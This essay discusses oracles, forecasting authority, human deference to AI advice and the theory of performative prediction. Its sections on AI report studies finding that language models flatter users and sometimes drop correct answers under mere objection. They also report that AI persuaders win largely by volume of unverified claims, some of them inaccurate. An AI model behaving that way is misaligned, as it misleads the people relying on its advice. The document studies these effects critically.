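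The pontiffs also had the unusual advantage that they could hardly be wrong about which days were court days, because their own rules helped to determine the answer. Cicero jokes in a speech that the legal experts, angry that people no longer needed them for the dates, made up new forms of words so that they would still have to take part in everything. The pontiffs still decided when to add an extra month to the calendar, and politicians suspected them of using this power to lengthen or shorten a magistrate's year in office. Caesar's calendar reform in 46 BC removed the need for these months.

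### The Azande poison oracle

The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard lived among the Azande, in what is now South Sudan, in the late 1920s. In *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937), he describes how they used poison to find out who had bewitched them or whether a journey would be safe. A man gave poison to a chicken and told the poison, for example, "If this man has bewitched me, kill the fowl." He then gave poison to a second chicken and reversed the instruction, so that this chicken's survival would confirm the accusation. If both chickens died, or both survived, there was no verdict.

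The second test exposes a poison that kills every chicken and prevents a stronger batch from favouring guilty verdicts. Suppose the poison kills 80% of chickens at random. The first chicken dies and the second survives in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of cases, which means guilty. The first survives and the second dies in another 16%, which means innocent. The other 68% give no verdict. Guilty and innocent verdicts are equally likely whatever the poison's strength, as long as both chickens face the same odds. But the test cannot show whether the poison detects witches, because tossing a fair coin would also produce guilty and innocent verdicts equally often.

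The Azande noticed when the oracle was wrong, and Evans-Pritchard records many of their explanations: someone had gathered the wrong plant, the poison was too old, the operator had broken a taboo on sex or certain foods, a ghost was angry, or a witch had interfered. The Azande could partly check some of these, and they did throw away batches of poison that killed every chicken. But when they blamed a witch, they were defending the oracle by appealing to the witchcraft it was supposed to detect, so a wrong answer could strengthen their belief in witchcraft.

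Many answers were never tested. If the oracle warned a man against a journey, he stayed at home and never learned whether it would have gone badly. If it named a witch, people usually had no independent way to check whether it had named the right person. Evans-Pritchard kept a supply of oracle poison for his household and neighbours to use, and said that following the oracle was as satisfactory a way of running his affairs as any other he knew.

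The oracle also supported the social order. The Azande generally excluded women from it, and poor young men could seldom afford the poison and chickens. Before colonial rule, serious cases such as adultery and murder by witchcraft went to the prince's oracle, and nobody could appeal against its verdict. A commoner might doubt his neighbour's poison, but he could not use his own to challenge the prince's. The prince chose the men who operated his oracle, so he had a final court that appeared independent of him.

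### Who controlled the answers

| Case | Who could consult | Who interpreted | How people explained failure | Who could overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assyrian livers | The king, and private clients | Diviners, using official handbooks at court | A fault in the ritual | The king, by revising his plan and asking again |
| Delphi | Cities and people who could travel | The Pythia, then the visitors | A misunderstanding or a corrupt Pythia | The city that had asked |
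| Roman sky-watching | Magistrates | Magistrates and augurs | A fault in procedure | The Senate in principle, Caesar in practice |
| Pontiffs' calendar | Citizens who asked | The pontiffs | The litigant had used the wrong day or words | Lawmakers, and anyone who could publish it |
| Azande poison | Mostly men who could afford it | The questioner and operator | Bad poison, a broken taboo or witchcraft | The prince's oracle |

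In most of these cases, authority depended less on accuracy than on who could ask the question and interpret the answer. The rulers of Assyria and the Azande princes controlled both for the most important questions. The Athenians left the answer to Delphi but interpreted it themselves, which let Themistocles argue for his own reading. Bibulus had the right to announce a sign, but he could not make Caesar stop because of it.

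Rulers who used divination for political ends may still have believed in the signs. Driediger-Murphy and Eidinow (2019), in *Ancient Divination and Experience*, accept that divination had political uses, such as bringing about agreement or delaying a decision, but warn that scholars who look only for these uses risk telling ancient people what they were "really" doing. Xenophon's *Anabasis* gives this warning some support. On the Black Sea coast, his army ran short of food because the sacrifices kept coming out against marching. Some soldiers suspected that Xenophon had persuaded the diviner to keep them there so that he could found a city, so he invited anyone who wished to attend the next sacrifice. The omens were still bad, and most of the army went hungry and waited. One officer led men out to find food without approval, and about five hundred of them died.

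The army is unlikely to have accepted that hardship if its leaders had only been pretending to believe. Belief also explains why rulers took the trouble to control oracles. Cleomenes would have gained nothing from the Pythia's false answer if the Spartans had not trusted her.

### Véliz on prediction and power

The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks that modern forecasters have inherited this kind of power. Her book *Prophecy* (2026) calls AI "the new oracle of Delphi". *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026), Martin Cohen's critical review in *The Philosopher*, quotes the lesson she most wants readers to remember, that predictions are often "power moves disguised as quests for knowledge".

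Véliz starts from the claim that there are no facts about the future, because it has not happened yet. A prediction is at best an educated guess, though it sounds like a description of the world. People are anxious about the future, so they often treat the guess as a fact and act on it, which can help make it come true. In the podcast *Prophecy* (Véliz and Green, 2026), she gives the example of a technology executive who sells AI and says that everyone will soon use it for everything. People who believe him may buy it for fear of being left behind.

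Véliz also tells a story about Louis XI of France in *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*. His astrologer correctly predicts that a lady of the court will die within a week. The king suspects that the astrologer either murdered her or has dangerous powers, and plans to have him thrown from a window. First, the king asks him how long he has left to live. The astrologer answers that he will die three days before the king, and the king lets him go. Writers told a similar story about the Roman emperor Tiberius, who apparently had astrologers thrown off cliffs, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics the perils of AI predictions*. The astrologer in Véliz's story saved himself with a prediction that nobody could test without risking the king's life. It worked only because his earlier prediction had come true, so his power depended partly on his record of accuracy.

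Véliz accepts weather forecasts, and predictions about whole populations for purposes such as public health. She mainly opposes using predictions to decide what individuals may do, such as whether someone gets a job. She also wants organisations to prepare for many possible futures instead of trying to predict one. The minister might follow this advice by making every bank hold more capital, without asking which bank will fail. That is often wise, but the minister would still need to forecast how large the losses might be to decide how much capital is enough.

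Cohen doubts the first step of the argument because he thinks some statements about tomorrow are already true, such as that two and two will make four. Véliz could grant him this, since arithmetic is not what worries her. More importantly, the step does not settle much. Even if there is no fact yet about whether a bank will fail next month, an educated guess can be much better than an uneducated one, and the minister can later compare the forecast with what happened.

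Véliz's political claims are harder to defend. She argues that democracy exists only while we do not know who will win an election, and that being able to predict what people will do is a sign of manipulation. It can be, as when a dictator's re-election is easy to forecast, but opinion polls may also predict a landslide because most voters have freely made up their minds. She also links Rome's obsession with divination to the fall of the Republic, pointing to horoscopes that said someone would become emperor. But Romans had consulted the gods throughout the Republic, and such horoscopes mattered mostly once there were emperors, so they are more likely to have been a result of the Republic's fall than a cause.

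### Keeping score

Véliz also says that predictions about people become more accurate because someone is determining what they will do, not because someone has discovered their future. The forecasting contests of 2026 are evidence against this as a general rule. The bots became almost as accurate as a team of professionals on questions such as how many cars Tesla would deliver, but could not make people buy the cars. The same results count against her claim that language models do not know what they do not know. The contests penalize overconfidence heavily, so a system that could not distinguish likely events from doubtful ones would have done badly.

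Nobody could have scored Delphi's prophecies this way, because scoring requires a question whose meaning is fixed beforehand, a date by which the answer will be known, and a record that includes the failures. The "wooden wall" had no fixed meaning, and we know of the reply mainly because Herodotus thought the story worth telling. The executive's claim that everyone will use AI for everything can't be scored either, since he gives no date and "everything" could mean almost anything. Véliz's comparison with oracles fits him much better than it fits a system that gives a bank an 80% chance of failing within a month.

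Some ancient forecasts could be checked. For centuries, Babylonian scholars kept diaries of the sky, the weather, river levels and prices, hoping to find the laws that connected them. Maul credits this work with the development of mathematical astronomy. Later scholars became good at predicting when an eclipse would happen, which anyone could confirm by watching the sky. Ritual still kept their claims about what the eclipse meant for the king from being tested. An expert could therefore predict eclipses correctly with no real knowledge of how the king would fare, and this success may well have made the claims about the king more believable. A supplier with an excellent record of predicting bank failures could gain similar undeserved trust when it advises on whether a rescue is fair.

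A single outcome also cannot disprove a probability. If a system gives a bank an 80% chance of failing and the bank survives, the supplier can fairly say that the forecast allowed for this. It cannot say so if half of the banks given 80% survive. Other excuses resemble those the Azande made for their poison oracle. The supplier may say that the user worded the question badly, that the data were old, or that the system was never meant for such cases. Any of these may be true, just as a batch of the oracle's poison could have been stale. The test is whether the supplier will say in advance which cases it excludes, so that it cannot drop the failures afterwards.

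Scoring also does not settle the old questions of who has control. The supplier may decide who can use the system and which results to publish, and officials may decide what to tell the minister about them. A minister can misuse even a good system. If small changes in wording change its answer, her officials can rephrase the question until they get the figure they want, much as a king could resubmit his plan. A public score would not reveal this unless someone had kept the discarded answers.

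The minister's own record would have a more awkward gap. If she rescues a bank and it survives, she cannot tell whether the warning was right, as with the king who outlived his eclipse. Banks she leaves alone provide a clean test, but if she follows the system, those will mostly be banks it predicted would survive, so the more often she acts on its warnings, the fewer of them she can check.

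## Why officials and citizens defer to machine advice

The minister can seldom check the system's warnings, so she must trust it partly for reasons other than its results. For decades psychologists have studied how people respond to advice from machines, and for most of that time they expected people to resist it.

### Aversion and appreciation

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book arguing that statistical formulas predicted better than clinicians, but the clinicians did not believe it. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) traced such resistance to how people react to mistakes. People who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

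Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported the opposite preference in *Algorithm appreciation*. In one of their experiments, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. Some participants read that it came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged those earlier guesses.

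The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice, as a share of the distance between their first guess and the advice. The average was 0.45 when people thought the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. If the minister first put the chance of failure at 40% and then read the system's estimate of 80%, she would move to 58% at the average for algorithmic advice and to 52% at the average for human advice.

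The two sets of results are compatible. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm fail, and Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also preferred the algorithm or were indifferent before they saw any results. People seem to trust a machine somewhat at first, then quickly lose that trust after they see it make an error. The minister would see an error when a bank that the system had rated as safe collapsed. She might abandon a good system after one such collapse, yet never notice its false alarms.

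People can also prefer an algorithm's advice to another person's and still trust it too little. The advice in the photograph experiment pooled 415 guesses and was almost perfect, so people who moved their estimates less than halfway towards it gave it too little weight. In another experiment, participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. When choosing between the algorithm's estimate and another participant's, 88% chose the algorithm's, but only 66% chose it over their own.

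Logg and colleagues gave the same four questions to 301 members of the public and 70 national security professionals, most of whom worked for the US government. The professionals were less receptive to advice than the public. They gave little weight to it whether it came from a person or an algorithm, and with algorithmic advice their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. Only three of the questions were forecasts, and on one of them the advice gave a 12% chance to something that then happened. The study is therefore thin evidence about experts' accuracy, but it suggests that a minister new to finance may defer to algorithmic advice more readily than officials who have forecast bank failures for years.

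A follow-up study, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020), found that people will use algorithms if they can "(even slightly) modify them". A supplier could use this finding to sell its product by letting officials adjust each forecast by up to two percentage points. Officials may then feel that the final figure is theirs, although an adjustment that small would hardly ever change a decision.

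### From trust to habit

Most of these experiments lasted minutes, so they measured people's first reactions. A habit of deferring takes longer to form, and people can develop one without being lazy or foolish.

Suppose a system is wrong in one case in twenty, and an official who checks its work catches half of the errors. He will find an error about once in forty checks, so there is a 60% chance that he will find none in his first twenty. He would also find none if the system were flawless, or if he could not recognise an error. He may reasonably conclude that the checks are a waste of time, and his superiors may move him to other work. The system would then continue to make errors at the same rate, with nobody looking for them.

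Some evidence suggests that people rarely check machine advice when they have the chance. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to verify them. That figure probably exaggerates the problem, because someone who wants to know when a shop closes has little reason to read the source. The decisions people make are better evidence than whether they click. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than those who stayed engaged with the reasoning.

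People may be more careful about moral questions. A 2026 paper in *Cognition* by Landes, Francis and Everett is titled *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. If that holds for ministers, a minister who accepts the 80% forecast without question might still resist advice about whether a rescue is fair.

### Officials who follow selectively

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for automation bias in public-sector decisions. In experiments in the Netherlands with 605 and 904 participants, they asked people to make decisions about teachers, giving them a prediction of each teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some participants read that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. People were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

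In the larger experiment, participants followed the advice more often when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, and it occurred whether the advice came from a machine or a person. Even an accurate system could therefore lead to biased decisions if officials accept its warnings about some groups and look for reasons to reject its warnings about others.

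In a third experiment, with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, the researchers again found no automation bias, but no selective adherence either. The experiment took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities used a discriminatory algorithm to investigate families who claimed childcare benefits. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, selective adherence is avoidable, though nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

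Comparing the machine with a human expert also limits what the experiments can show about automation bias. If participants trusted both too much, but equally, the comparison would show no difference. The results are evidence against people deferring more to machines than to experts, but not against their deferring too much to both.

American judges do not automatically follow a formula, even a good one. From 2011, a Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when they set bail, and made release without a cash payment the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that bail decisions changed markedly at first, but the change eroded as judges returned to their old habits. Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that judges were more likely to override the default for Black defendants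 at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. This looks like selective adherence in real decisions, although judges see things in court that do not appear in the records researchers use.

The Kentucky judges had years of experience, independent tenure and a view of the defendant, and they could disagree with the score at little risk to themselves. A junior official with a weekend deadline has none of these advantages, and may also fear blame for overriding the system. The Kentucky results may therefore be weak evidence of how she would respond to a score.

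### Reasons on the screen

A risk score is only a number, whereas many language models now display a chain of reasoning before they answer. Lack and colleagues argue that this display makes a system look like a thinking person to whom a user could hand over a judgement. They do not claim that the display is enough to produce deference. Few of us would ask a stranger to calculate a dose of medicine just because the stranger can think. The user must also believe that the system knows better than she does, and Lack and colleagues think that decades of publicity about machines beating doctors have encouraged this belief. They cite a review that found that very few of the studies claiming that machines beat doctors were designed in a way that could support the claim.

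The reasoning steps that an AI model displays are often a summary by a smaller model, and may not match the process that produced the answer. Lack and colleagues cite work suggesting that an explanation can increase trust even when its content is random. They fear that users will then extend this trust from one task to others.

The paper is a conceptual argument, and its recommendation that developers stop asking models to give users reasons goes further than its evidence. With only the figure of 80%, the minister would not know whom to call. If the system also writes that its forecast assumes large depositors will stay, she can call the bank's treasurer and ask whether they are leaving. Her check is useful even if the stated assumption played no part in producing the figure.

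An experiment could test which effect is stronger. Researchers could give some officials forecasts with reasons and others the same forecasts without reasons, make some of the forecasts wrong, and count how many errors each group caught.

### When the user objects

The minister might also tell the system she thinks it is wrong. Alnasser and colleagues tested 14 language models on 2,310 such exchanges. Each began with a question and the model's answer. The researchers then objected, for example by telling the model that its answer was completely false or that it was unqualified to give advice, and recorded its reply.

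The models validated the user, by apologising, praising or agreeing with her, in 85% of their replies, but they kept their original claim in 65%. They softened the claim in 18% of replies, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with another in 1.5%. They apologised explicitly in a third of replies, and kept the claim intact in 59% of those. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of cases and a small DeepSeek model in 40%, but the differences between models did not simply follow their capability.

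When users asked for advice, the models often responded to an objection by referring them to someone else. They did so in 57% of replies about health, 49% about law and 33% about finance, compared with 6% for factual questions. Referral is sensible for a patient who can see a doctor, but less useful to a minister whose experts have retired.

These figures do not show how often the models were right to keep their answers. The objections came from templates and contained no new evidence, so a model with a correct answer should have kept it. The labels are also uncertain. The language model that sorted the replies agreed with a human expert on what had happened to the claim in 71% of a sample, about as often as two human experts agreed with each other.

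Still, the replies suggest two ways an objection could mislead the person who makes it. If the system thanks the minister for an excellent question and repeats its forecast, she may feel it has considered her doubts when nothing has changed. If it changes its forecast, she may think she has corrected an error when she has only insisted. Alnasser and colleagues cite earlier work in which models reversed about 46% of their answers when a user merely asked whether they were sure. She needs a system that changes its forecast when she offers a good reason and not otherwise. She could test this by giving it a false reason and a true one on separate occasions.

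### Persuasion by volume

So far, the system has given advice without trying to persuade anyone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems instructed to persuade with people who had good reasons to try hard. The study first appeared in June and covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy for the United Kingdom on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, winners of a persuasion tournament, debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and professional canvassers who had typically held some 10,000 conversations.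 The best persuaders could win £1,000.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders. The coached debaters had practised against the AI and seen what it would have written in their place. They made 54% more checkable claims than before, but their gain in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance.

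The AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

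Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the other party had lied or made things up. They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

Being persuaded differs somewhat from deferring. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine, although getting 294 words in under a second must have given many of them a strong hint that it was a machine. People who changed their minds may have weighed the arguments themselves. But nobody can check 37 claims in 14 minutes, so they must have accepted most of the facts on trust. A minister who reads a long, fluent briefing is in much the same position. She may believe she has thought the question through when she has only reasoned correctly from premises she had no time to verify.

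The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to an AI system or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. This is reassuring for elections that are months away, unless people talk to chatbots repeatedly, but it does not help the minister, who has to sign on Sunday.

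There are other reasons for caution. The participants were volunteers talking to strangers, and a trusted colleague may persuade better than any debater. The human persuaders could not paste in prepared text, which a lobbyist would do. And a forecasting system is not instructed to persuade by default.

### Losing the skill to do without the machine

Deferring to a system is different from losing the skill to do the work oneself. An official can defer for years and keep the skill, or she can lose it through lack of practice even if she reads the system's output critically. Loss of skill is harder to reverse than deference, because a minister who regrets trusting the system can stop at once, but training a bank examiner takes time.

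The best-known evidence comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, and an AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four centres in Poland that introduced such a system in late 2021. The doctors used it for some patients and not for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

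The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The detection rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. The doctors were experienced, and the change took only months.

The study cannot prove that the AI caused the decline, because the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without it. Other changes at the centres, such as a heavier workload or healthier patients, could have contributed. The sample was also small, with nineteen doctors in one country.

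Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have grown used to a box appearing around each growth and searched less carefully when no box appeared, while still being able to recognise an adenoma as well as ever. A reminder might fix inattention, but doctors who had lost skill would need retraining. The study did not follow the doctors without AI for long enough to distinguish inattention from lost skill. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then have all of them work without it for several months to see whether any gap between the groups closed.

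Bank examiners may be more vulnerable to losing their skills than these doctors, who still performed every colonoscopy by hand and worked without AI on some of their patients. An examiner whose ministry has stopped sending people to inspect banks gets no practice at all. Once her judgement is worse than the system's, following the system is the better choice in each case, even if her judgement was once better.

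### Chatbots in government

British ministers differ in how they use chatbots. Tech.eu reports, citing a freedom of information request, that the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had not used any for ministerial business since their appointments in September 2025. Kendall's predecessor, Peter Kyle, had asked ChatGPT for policy advice and for suggestions of podcasts to appear on. A government spokesperson said that ministers concentrate on steering the work and making the final decisions.

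Machine advice is most likely to reach ministers through their officials. The British government expects its officials to use AI, and officials write the briefings that ministers read. A minister who has never used a chatbot may still base her decision on a paragraph that a chatbot wrote, and a request for her own chat history would not reveal it.

Irish government departments have tried to limit how officials use AI. In April 2026, The Irish Times collected ministers' answers to parliamentary questions about these limits. Under the finance department's interim strategy, officials should use AI only as an aid, and should not use it to generate memos for the government, ministerial speeches or replies to parliamentary questions. The health department forbids generative AI for official work unless there is an approved business case. The transport department allows AI to write first drafts of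 some documents, which staff must review in full, and the enterprise department allows it to support decisions if staff make their own value judgements. The climate and energy department does not use AI.

Most of these rules govern who writes the text, which is easier to police than who forms the judgement. The public expenditure department bars AI from writing memos but permits it for background research. An official there could ask a chatbot whether the government should rescue a bank, rewrite the answer in his own words and still comply with the rule. Rewriting the answer might help him notice a weak argument, but it would not help him notice that one was missing. The minister would have no sign that the advice came from a machine.

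Judges and legislators use these systems too. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, a December 2025 essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, mentions a Colombian judge who used AI to help make a ruling in 2023 and an American appeals judge, Kevin Newsom, who has consulted it about the ordinary meaning of words in statutes. About a fifth of staff in American state legislatures reported using AI by the end of 2024. The essay notes that judges may have no duty to disclose their use of AI, so the known cases are probably a small part of the total.

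The essay also mentions the first law written entirely by AI, a city ordinance passed in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in 2023. The councillor who proposed it revealed only after the vote that ChatGPT had written it. His colleagues did not know this when they voted, so if they deferred to anyone, it was to him and not to the machine.

In September 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as his minister for public procurement and promised that it would make tenders free of corruption. Diella had until then been a virtual assistant on the government's online services site. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so Diella held no formal authority of its own. Any real authority would depend on whether officials could reject its assessment of a bid and how often they did so. The government said little at the time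 about how people would oversee it.

A month later, Rama announced 83 more assistants, one for each of his party's members of parliament, to record debates and suggest how to respond. They attracted attention mainly because he called them Diella's children. They could matter more than the minister, because a member who missed a debate would have to rely on the assistant's account of it.

### Trusting a chatbot more than a politician

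Some surveys suggest that many people would welcome algorithms in government. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, the Center for the Governance of Change at IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries whether they would replace some members of their national parliament with an algorithm. Among the Europeans, 51% were in favour. Support reached 66% in Spain, but 69% of people in the United Kingdom were against. In 2025 the Collective Intelligence Project, which surveys people around the world about AI, reported that its respondents trusted their chatbots more than their elected representatives.

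Such answers may reflect distrust of politicians more than trust in machines. In many countries, elected representatives are among the least trusted groups in surveys, so almost any alternative rates well. Trusting a chatbot also differs from trusting a politician. Someone may trust a chatbot to explain a tax form and distrust a politician to keep a promise, but still not want the chatbot to set the tax. And people who answer online surveys probably use chatbots more than people those surveys don't reach.

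The Collective Intelligence Project also found that people trusted chatbots more than the companies that make them. This complicates the case for giving a chatbot political authority, because the company can change how it answers. Respondents may picture a neutral adviser that nobody owns. They might answer differently if they were told which company supplied the system and asked who should prevail when it recommended a rescue and the elected minister refused.

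## Predictions that change what they predict

The forecast that the minister's bank had an 80% chance of failing has so far stayed inside her ministry. Suppose a newspaper publishes it on Saturday evening. Depositors who read it may move their money before Monday, and a bank that could have survived its losses may fail because of the withdrawals. The forecast would then have helped cause the failure, and the forecaster would appear right.

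Economists have worried for about a century about predictions that change what they predict, now called performative predictions. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Prediction* (2023), he thought that any forecast with enough authority would change what people did, and so the outcome. Twenty years later, the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter, notes that he illustrated the idea with an invented bank run but applied it mainly to racial discrimination.

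### Can a public forecast come true?

Herbert Simon, who studied election forecasts, answered Morgenstern in 1954. So did Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*. They distinguished private forecasts, which cannot affect events, from public ones, which can, and asked when a public forecast could still come true.

Suppose a bank's owners put in more money when they read a bad forecast, so that publishing a forecast *p* makes the probability of failure *R*(*p*) = 0.6 − 0.5*p*. A forecaster who keeps her forecast private can correctly estimate 60%. If she publishes 60%, the owners add money and the probability falls to 30%. But if she publishes 40%, the probability becomes 40%, so her forecast is right even though the owners acted on it.

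A public forecast can remain correct after people react to it if the probability of the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast. If the forecaster publishes 0%, the true probability cannot be lower than her forecast, and if she publishes 100%, it cannot be higher. At some forecast from 0% to 100%, the two must therefore be equal. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that this result may fail in a model of a whole economy unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. Even when a correct public forecast exists, there may be more than one, and the argument provides no method for finding one.

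### One bank and two correct forecasts

Suppose depositors start a run on any bank whose published risk of failure is 30% or more. A bank has a 90% chance of failing if it suffers a run and a 5% chance otherwise.

| Published forecast | Banks that then fail | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.0475 |
| 20% | 5% | 0.07 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |

If a forecaster publishes a 5% chance of failure for each of a hundred such banks, about five will fail, and if she publishes 90%, about ninety will. Both forecasts are calibrated, because the failure rate matches whichever figure she publishes. Whoever picks the figure therefore largely decides how many banks fail, but no one could tell from a calibration check that there was a choice.

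A dishonest firm could do even better. Suppose it publishes a 5% chance of failure for fifty banks that are its clients and a 90% chance for fifty others, although all hundred are alike. If the banks then fail at those rates, its forecasts are calibrated in both groups and its average Brier score is about 0.07. A rival who gave every bank the overall failure rate of 47.5% would score about 0.25 on the same outcomes. The firm would seem skilled at telling weak banks from sound ones, even though its own forecasts had made half of them weak.

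This can also happen without dishonesty. Suppose the system's first forecast is 35%. Depositors run, and 90% of the banks fail. Engineers retrain the system on those results, and it forecasts 90%, which matches the next year's failures. If the first forecast had been 25%, only 5% of the banks would have failed, and the retrained system would have forecast 5%. An investigator could uncover the problem by withholding the forecasts for randomly chosen banks and counting how many of them failed.

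### Stable models and optimal models

In 2020, Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues gave machine learning researchers a general way to describe this feedback. A forecasting model has adjustable numbers called parameters, written *θ*. The distribution map, *D*, links each model to the pattern of cases and outcomes that appears once people use it, written *D*(*θ*). Ordinary machine learning assumes that this pattern is the same whichever model people use.

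Let Risk(*θ*, *D*) be a model's average error on data that follow the pattern *D*. A model *θ*\* is performatively stable if, for every other model *θ*,

Risk(*θ*\*, *D*(*θ*\*)) ≤ Risk(*θ*, *D*(*θ*\*)).

In other words, no other model would have better predicted the world that exists after *θ*\* comes into use. The model is performatively optimal if, for every other model *θ*,

Risk(*θ*\*, *D*(*θ*\*)) ≤ Risk(*θ*, *D*(*θ*)).

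This compares *θ*\* with how well each alternative would predict the world that the alternative itself would bring about.

In the bank example, the forecasts of 5% and 90% are both stable, but only 5% is optimal, because its Brier score is lower. This result depends on the numbers in the example. If runs destroyed 97% of banks, a forecast of 97% would score about 0.03, which is lower than the score for 5%. The optimal forecast would then be the one that caused the runs, so an engineer who told a system only to minimise its error would in effect be telling it to cause them.

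Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways to reduce prediction error, which they call learning and steering. A forecast of 97% would get a very poor score of 0.89 if depositors ignored it, so all of its accuracy comes from steering.

Stability is much easier to check than optimality. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) that a model's users can test its stability on data from after its release. To test its optimality, they would have to know what would have happened if they had released each of the other models. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data users see do not contradict the model.

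Retraining leads to a stable model if people's reactions are mild enough. In the example of the owners who put in more money, suppose the forecaster starts at 60% and then publishes each year's failure rate as her next forecast. Her next forecasts will be 30%, 45% and 37.5%, each half as far from 40% as the one before. If the owners reacted more than twice as strongly, the swings would grow.

### Perdomo's theorems

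The 1954 papers showed only that a correct public forecast could exist. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proved that calibrated forecasts can always be found efficiently, even when people's reactions jump, as the depositors' reactions do at 30%.

His tests check more than the overall average. Let *x* be what the forecaster knows about a case, *p* her forecast, and *y* the outcome (1 or 0, as in the Brier score). Each test uses a function *c*(*x*, *p*) and checks whether *c*(*x*, *p*)(*y* − *p*) averages close to zero. For example, if *c* is 1 for small banks and 0 for others, the test checks whether forecasts for small banks are right on average.

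One algorithm he uses bases each forecast on past errors in similar cases. If forecasts near 20% have been too low and those near 40% too high, it searches for a figure in between at which the errors balance. It works even if an opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome, so it also works however the public reacts. The final forecaster picks at random among the rules the algorithm used at each step. With a hundred times as many cases, the guaranteed limit on its error is ten times smaller. The theorem assumes that forecasts affect outcomes but not *x*, so it does not cover banks that make their accounts look better to get a better forecast.

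For yes-or-no outcomes, Perdomo also proved that a forecaster who passes a suitable set of these tests is performatively stable, but her forecasts may still be useless. In his example, the true probability of an event is one percentage point above the published forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise, so no single forecast is exactly right. A forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between 50% and very slightly more than 50% will be one point too low half the time and one point too high the other half. These errors cancel out in the tests, even though she says "about 50%" every time. Her average squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this example, and her forecasts explain none of the variation in what happens.

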